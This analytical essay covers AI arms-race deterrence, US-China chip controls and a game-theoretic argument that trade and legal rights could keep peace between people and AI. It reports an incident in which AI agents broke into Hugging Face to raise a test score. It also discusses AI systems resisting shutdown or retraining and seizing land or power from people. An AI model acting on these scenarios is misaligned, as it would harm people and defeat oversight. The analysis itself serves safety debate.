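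Their first answer holds if governments can tell the dangerous methods from the others. The second depends on how often sabotage succeeds. If dominance is worth 100 and a project costs 10, the attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage succeeds at least nine times in ten. If protecting the project from sabotage raises its cost to 30, a success rate of seven in ten is enough to deter the attempt, but the protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed.

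### Would rivals see the danger in time?

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments cannot watch one another closely enough for deterrence to work. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model that needed much less money and hardware than its American competitors. Governments would also have to monitor many laboratories at once, and a spy watching for danger can also steal the rival's methods.

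A government might therefore miss a breakthrough, or mistake a harmless computing project for one and attack it. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. But attacking a rival's data centre does not stop its hackers from attacking yours, so striking first gives less of an advantage than it did against bombers parked on an airfield.

David Abecassis, another critic, objects that recursive AI development could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. They also argue that warnings can work without precise limits. Their example is that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down its power grid. This example is weaker than it looks, because an approaching superintelligence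 would be harder to recognise than a blackout, and experts disagree about how to do it.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that victims may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need attribution, because developers who expect to lose a project will be deterred no matter who would destroy it. That is true of developers, but a government that can hide its part in an attack has less to fear from retaliation and may attack sooner. The victim of an accidental computer failure might also blame a rival and retaliate.

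Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. This is fair, and inspections and regular talks would help in either case. But Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer "outright preventive war" if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. For such a state, the deterrent must keep others from building superintelligence, and the state must believe that it will.

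### A danger that experts dispute

Before 1914 soldiers argued about whether infantry could cross a fire-zone, but nobody doubted that rifles kill. People today disagree about how destructive AI will be. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) compares AI to electricity and dismisses "fanciful notions of superintelligence next year". On that view, people who speak of an arms race are mistaking a contest between companies for one between nations. If so, governments have much less reason to race, but they also have much less to fear from the result.

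Some scientists on the wartime atomic bomb project worried that the first explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton later said that he would have stopped the work if the risk of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. His colleagues could calculate from known physics that the fire would not spread. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a superintelligence, so each government can believe the estimate that suits it.

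The leaders of the two main rivals also disagree. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi Jinping said during a visit to Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity.

A frightening accident can make a danger more believable. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training its own models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His colleague Leo Gao compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for a coordinated slowdown. The incident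 is good evidence that a company can hold back once a danger is plain. But nobody died, and governments learned much less about what to fear from the breach than they did from Hiroshima.

Leaders may also doubt that AI would be disastrous for their own country. Everybody would suffer if a superintelligence escaped control, but one that obeyed its makers would threaten only their rivals. A government confident in its own engineers could therefore see superintelligence mainly as an advantage.

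### The fear of falling behind

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A lead this small makes a pause risky for the leader. If China kept working at full speed, a six-week halt would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead. This is a commitment problem, because China cannot easily bind itself to stay behind, and the United States cannot easily promise not to exploit its lead. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked Washington to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai reports a similar argument, that laboratories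 in several countries would have to stop together and that others would have to be able to verify it.

Wildeford and Delaney find the small gap more reassuring, because it makes a decisive advantage for either country unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could quickly turn a small lead into an enormous one. The dispute over recursion therefore matters more than the size of today's gap. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, falling behind for a year is harmful but bearable, and governments can wait. If recursion works as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, every government has a reason to go first and to stop its rivals from doing so. An essay in Lawfare warns that leaders who think the race is existential and will be over in a few years could rationalise almost anything to win it.

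### How much companies have slowed down

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on missile treaties. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, did not think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". In September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

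On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). For 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it to research better models.

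The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of these measures. In its model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Most progress continued during the six weeks because Anthropic's other research did. The 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the coming acceleration. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to consider would postpone it by about two months.

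Lifland thinks safety requires a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, and therefore an agreement with China. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

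The delay still shows that Anthropic was willing to lose some ground for the sake of caution, because six weeks matters in a race where American companies are often only a few months apart. But one of the delay's two main purposes was to protect the model from theft, which also helps preserve a lead over China. By Hendrycks and Khoja's own reasoning, better protection could even alarm a weaker state that was relying on stealing the best models.

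### Agreements between governments

At their September meeting in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Such a channel addresses one of Arnold's worries, because a government that suspects an attack can at least ask about it. But the channel cannot make the answer believable, which is how Fearon explained why Germany did not simply ask Russia whether it would fight.

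Days later Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

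After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) also reports an agreement on basic safety rules. But Trump told the wider meeting that he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), and the two governments left their disputes over AI chips unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

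Xi sounded more willing than Trump to cooperate. In Shenzhen he urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and again called for the technology to stay under human control, as EconoTimes also reported. An American government that wanted a mutual halt might therefore find him willing to discuss one, but China is still trying to catch up.

In 2026 the United States and China agreed on some rules for using AI and on a way to report accidents, but neither has agreed to build AI more slowly. The Hague conference of 1899 had similar results. The powers agreed to restrict a few weapons, such as expanding bullets, and set up a court of arbitration, but they did not limit their armaments.

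### Comparisons with 1914

Writers on AI invoke the Cold War more often than 1914, as in the name MAIM and Anthropic's reference to missile treaties, and few mention Bloch or Angell. But in May 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, told *The Economist* that the United States and China were in a "classic pre-World War One situation", with little room for concessions on either side. He thought AI left them only five to ten years to learn to live together. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from the First World War to Avoid the Next One* draws a broader parallel, citing revolutionary military technology, the sudden rise of a new power, and proxy wars.

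Deterrence held in the Cold War but failed in July 1914, so it matters which case AI resembles more. The conditions for restraint are closer to those of 1914, because leaders disagree about how bad the danger is, some hope to escape it, and nobody has yet seen the worst. Amodei also shows some of the same fatalism, since he leans towards staying in front because he believes a pause is infeasible. Lifland replies that the United States should pause its AI research first and then try hard to negotiate with China. That would at least test whether the race is inevitable, as Grey's proposals for mediation might have tested whether the war was.

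The comparison fits less well in other respects. Private companies do most of the work on AI, so a government can regulate a race that it does not run. Neither side has a mobilisation timetable that forces it to invade a neighbour within days. Governments can still choose not to build the most dangerous AI systems, which do not exist yet, whereas the armies of 1914 already had their rifles and guns.

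However, AI may be harder to manage because the timing of the threat is less certain. The German General Staff could count Russia's new railway lines and name 1917 as the year by which it would be too late to fight. Forecasts of superintelligence differ by decades, so a government that fears a rival's breakthrough cannot be sure how long it can safely wait.

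## The argument that economic integration will restrain AI rivals and AI systems

A government that fears a rival's breakthrough might still hold back if a war would cut it off from the chips its own AI needs. This is close to Angell's argument, which people now apply to both states and AI systems. The argument about states is that the United States, China and Taiwan would lose shared supply chains, markets and research by fighting. The argument about AI systems is that even a very capable AI with its own goals would gain more by trading with people than by taking what they have. Either claim could be true without the other, since an AI might eventually be able to do without people, while a state still has to feed its citizens.

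### Who depends on whom

No country can make an advanced AI chip alone.

| Input | Main suppliers | Who relies on them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | Nvidia and other American companies | Most AI developers |
| Lithography machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, in the Netherlands | Every maker of the most advanced chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC, in Taiwan | Nvidia and most of its competitors |
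| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Designers of AI chips |
| Refined rare earths | China | Makers of motors, missiles and precision machinery |

The suppliers also depend on one another. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss and makes its light sources in San Diego. A shortage of memory limits how many AI chips anybody can build, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports. Several countries can therefore stop the others' production, but none could quickly replace what it would lose.

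The American and Chinese markets are less closely linked than they were. Nvidia earned about an eighth of its revenue in China in the year to January 2025. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that its share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Research still moves between the two countries more freely than chips do. MacroPolo, an American research group, found that nearly half of the leading AI researchers of 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and many of them worked in the United States. But research ties are a weak restraint, because a country that goes to war keeps what it has already learned.

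### The silicon shield

In 2000 the journalist Craig Addison argued that Taiwan's electronics industry was a "silicon shield" for the island, because an invasion would damage companies worldwide. TSMC later came to make about nine-tenths of the most advanced chips. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. China might refrain from attacking because it needs Taiwanese chips itself, or because it expects the United States to defend a supplier it cannot do without.

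American dependence on chips made in Taiwan is declining as TSMC builds factories in Arizona. In September 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed making half of the chips the United States needs domestically, which Taiwan rejected. China's dependence has also declined, because American rules already keep Chinese companies from ordering their best AI chips from TSMC, so they would lose less in a war.

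Suppose China and the United States would each lose 40 units of value if Taiwan's chip industry were destroyed. If China counts each American loss as a gain worth half as much, it ends up 20 worse off, so the prospect deters it. If export controls have already cut China's loss to 15, the same destruction leaves it 5 better off. Controls meant to slow a rival can therefore also remove a reason for its restraint. This example doesn't predict an attack, because China would lose much more than chips in a war.

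It is also unclear how much the silicon shield has deterred China. Beijing has claimed Taiwan since 1949 and put off an invasion for 38 years before TSMC was founded in 1987. The width of the strait and the American navy gave it good reasons to wait. Those reasons still apply, so the shield may be only one of several causes of the peace.

### Supply chains as weapons

In *Weaponized interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how states can use economic ties for coercion. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections. A state with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or shut an enemy out (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman tested the theory on the internet and on SWIFT, the Belgian-based system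 that banks use to send one another payment messages. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials searched SWIFT's records for terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

The United States and China have each used chokepoints against the other.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences to sell China advanced AI chips | |
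| December 2024 | | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | | Requires licences to export seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to companies that listed firms own | Adds five rare earths and claims control over foreign goods that contain Chinese ones |
| November 2025 | Suspends the extended blacklist for a year | Suspends the October controls and the gallium ban for a year |
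| January 2026 | Agrees to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case | |
| November 2026 | Extends its suspension by two months and restricts the remote use of chips | Extends its suspensions by two months |

The truce of November 2025 is the best recent evidence that dependence restrains the American and Chinese governments. Each had found a measure that would seriously hurt the other, and both suspended those measures. They renewed the truce a year later. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended its suspension of the October rare-earth controls on 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect the same day, and both suspensions now end on 10 January 2027. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs,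 unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reports that these steps followed a video call between the two sides three days earlier.

But the truce is narrow. China's April 2025 licensing rules still cover dysprosium and terbium, which strengthen the magnets in missiles. China suspended its gallium ban only until 27 January, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Its ban on sales to American military users never lapsed, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Both countries are also using the truce to become less vulnerable. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner. That December, Reuters reported that a Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype of a kind of lithography machine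 that only ASML sells.

### Closing the gaps in the chip controls

The United States has both tightened and loosened its restrictions on chip exports to China. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if it paid a quarter of the proceeds to the American government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The rule requires exporters to certify that American buyers have enough of the chips and that the Chinese buyer has adequate security.

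Other rules tightened. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that a Chinese-owned company needs a licence even if it receives the chips in another country (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). Chinese companies could still rent computing from data centres abroad that other firms owned. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this too, by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American companies there, and threatens import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

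These countries have played a role like that of Germany's neutral neighbours in the First World War. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It also counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the new rule. It thinks Chinese laboratories may now train their models at home. If they do, American officials will have used the chokepoint at the expense of the panopticon, because they will find it harder to tell how much computing power their rival is using.

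### Do controls reduce expected trade?

Copeland's theory predicts that a dependent state becomes more dangerous when it expects to lose its trade, and two-month extensions of the truce give little reason to expect that trade will last. Even if each extension had a 95 per cent chance of being renewed, the truce would have about a 40 per cent chance of lasting three years (0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40). In the German Marshall Fund's *From Economic Warfare to Global War?*, Ian Lesser warns that falling interdependence can be destabilising. He doubts that it would lead directly to a deliberate war, but thinks governments that feel they have nothing left to lose would act more recklessly after an accidental clash.

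Economic interdependence has also provoked opposition. An essay for CNA (2026), the Singaporean broadcaster, points out that trade with China made the United States richer overall, but particular regions lost their industries, and the resulting anger fed nationalism and protectionism. Angell paid more attention to the gains of nations than to who within them would lose.

The record since 2022 does not fit Copeland's gloomier prediction, however. China lost access to the best American chips and responded with export controls on minerals, smuggling and heavy spending on its own chipmakers. A country that expects to replace its imports within a few years has good reason to wait, as Russia had in 1914. The danger would increase if Chinese leaders came to believe that the country with the most computing power would soon gain a lasting lead in AI. They would then think they had no time to build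 substitutes, and would see the American controls as part of an attempt to defeat China for good. How provocative the controls are therefore depends partly on how fast Chinese leaders think AI could improve itself, which is disputed.

### A trading game between people and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the most detailed case that trade could keep the peace between people and AI. Salib is a law professor and Goldstein a philosopher. They consider AI systems about as capable as people, with partly different goals, which stand some chance of winning a fight but could also lose it. Under present law such a system is property. Its owner has every reason to switch it off or retrain it, and it has every reason to resist. They represent this "state of nature" with the following payoffs:

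| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise not to delete AI systems would be a weak remedy. People could still make an AI work for them all day. They would have to give it more than 1,000 units of value to keep it from rebelling, and keep more than 3,000 for themselves to do better than leaving it alone. They could meet both conditions with 5,000 units to divide, but not with 3,999. People could also break the promise later. The two sides could not simply sign a treaty, because if one destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce it.

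Salib and Goldstein propose instead to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. In their model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two sides can keep trading indefinitely. An attack yields at most 5,000, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more from trade than it could have gained by attacking.

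This total depends on how patient each side is. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally only require more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each side values every exchange 0.1 per cent less than the one before, because it is impatient or fears that the trading will end, even an infinite series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, so attacking is better. Larger gains from each exchange would restore their result, and they describe their figures as schematic.

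Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome even after trade becomes possible, because neither side wants to be trading when the other attacks. If a future of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should choose trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would make people's peaceful intentions credible. They would not give AI systems rights to privacy, copying or self-improvement, because these could quickly shift the balance of power or hide such a shift.

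Part of their evidence comes from human conflicts. They note that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and that Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace. They also say that scholars generally find that trade reduces war, but the research is more divided than that. None of this evidence involves a party that could learn to do without the other entirely.

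### When people's resources are worth more than their work

Trade continues only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AI to eventually surpass people at every valuable task, so they rely on comparative advantage, the principle that a less able worker can still be worth hiring when the more able one has more valuable work to do. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its machines and save its chips for more valuable work.

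Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, criticized this reasoning in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He pointed out that comparative advantage compares trade with no trade, not with killing the other party and taking its land. Horses illustrate the problem. The United States had more than 20 million in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still work, but most horses' work was worth less than their feed.

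Suppose an AI gains 5 units of resources a year by trading with a community whose land and energy would yield it 60 a year if it took them. If the takeover uses up 200 units, the AI would recover them in less than four years. Comparative advantage guarantees only that the gain from trade is more than zero. Salib and Goldstein accept much of this. They write that an AI short of energy, which people also need, would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that chips, which people can live without, will remain the scarcer resource. But chip factories and data centres use a great deal of electricity, so an AI that wanted more chips would soon want more power as well.

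Another defence is that people, unlike horses, own property. AI systems that traded with one another would need courts and secure titles, and robbing people might make every other owner fear for their own property. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that people should rely more on shared law than on giving machines the right values. History supports this defence only in part. In the 1830s the United States drove the Cherokee from their land in Georgia, although the Cherokee traded with their neighbours and had won a case in the Supreme Court. American citizens still trusted their own contracts because they could see that the government treated them differently. AI systems could distinguish themselves from people in the same way.

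The argument from property is stronger if anyone attempting a takeover would still risk heavy losses. People might keep enough control over weapons and power stations to make an attack risky, and AI systems with different goals might side with them against an aggressor. Both deterrents depend on a balance of force, so trade would be only part of what kept the peace.

### Can an attacker seize the wealth that AI creates?

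Angell thought a conqueror could not profit from conquering an industrial country because the country's wealth depends on credit and a willing population. How well this argument applies to AI depends on what the attacker is trying to take.

The pre-1914 argument that a conqueror cannot seize a rival's wealth applies well to the market value of AI companies. ABC News reported in December 2026 that Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in market value since its shares peaked in October, though its chips worked as well as before. An army that captured Nvidia's headquarters would destroy much more of the company's market value and could keep almost none of it.

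The argument also works fairly well for chip factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that "Nobody can control TSMC by force", because the factories need constant contact with foreign suppliers of parts, chemicals and software. Brooks's argument about dispersed production applies too. *Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories if China invaded. If Liu is right, China could not use them for long anyway, so the threat adds little. Neither the threat nor the factories' dependence on foreign suppliers would deter an attacker that mainly wanted to deny the chips to the United States.

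Data centres are easier to use after capture. The owner could erase its models or wreck the machines before leaving, but if the chips survived, the conqueror could run its own AI on them. It would need electricity, spare parts and some technicians, but not the goodwill of a whole population. It could keep using the chips until they failed, even if the country's economy had collapsed.

Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are the easiest to take. A trillion of them, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. The thief needs neither credit nor the owner's co-operation. But such theft doesn't require conquest, and a state that can copy a rival's model has less reason to invade. The stolen model would also soon be outdated, because the thief would not have captured the researchers who were building the next one.

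Automated production would weaken Angell's premise most. A conqueror with factories that ran without workers could keep the output for its own use, so it would need neither a willing population nor paying customers. AI could also watch the skilled people who remained, which would reduce the difficulty Brooks saw in occupying a knowledge economy. But automated factories would still need materials and parts from many countries, and a defeated government could leave behind AI trained to sabotage its new owners.

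Angell's reasoning also applies if the attacker is an AI. An AI that turned on people today would soon lack electricity, repairs and new chips, which gives people some protection. But Salib and Goldstein regard present systems as too weak to be a serious threat anyway. The protection would shrink as robots took over mines, power stations and chip factories, while the AI became more capable. AI would still need people until every essential industry could run without them, and chipmaking may be among the slowest to reach that point because it relies on thousands of specialised suppliers.
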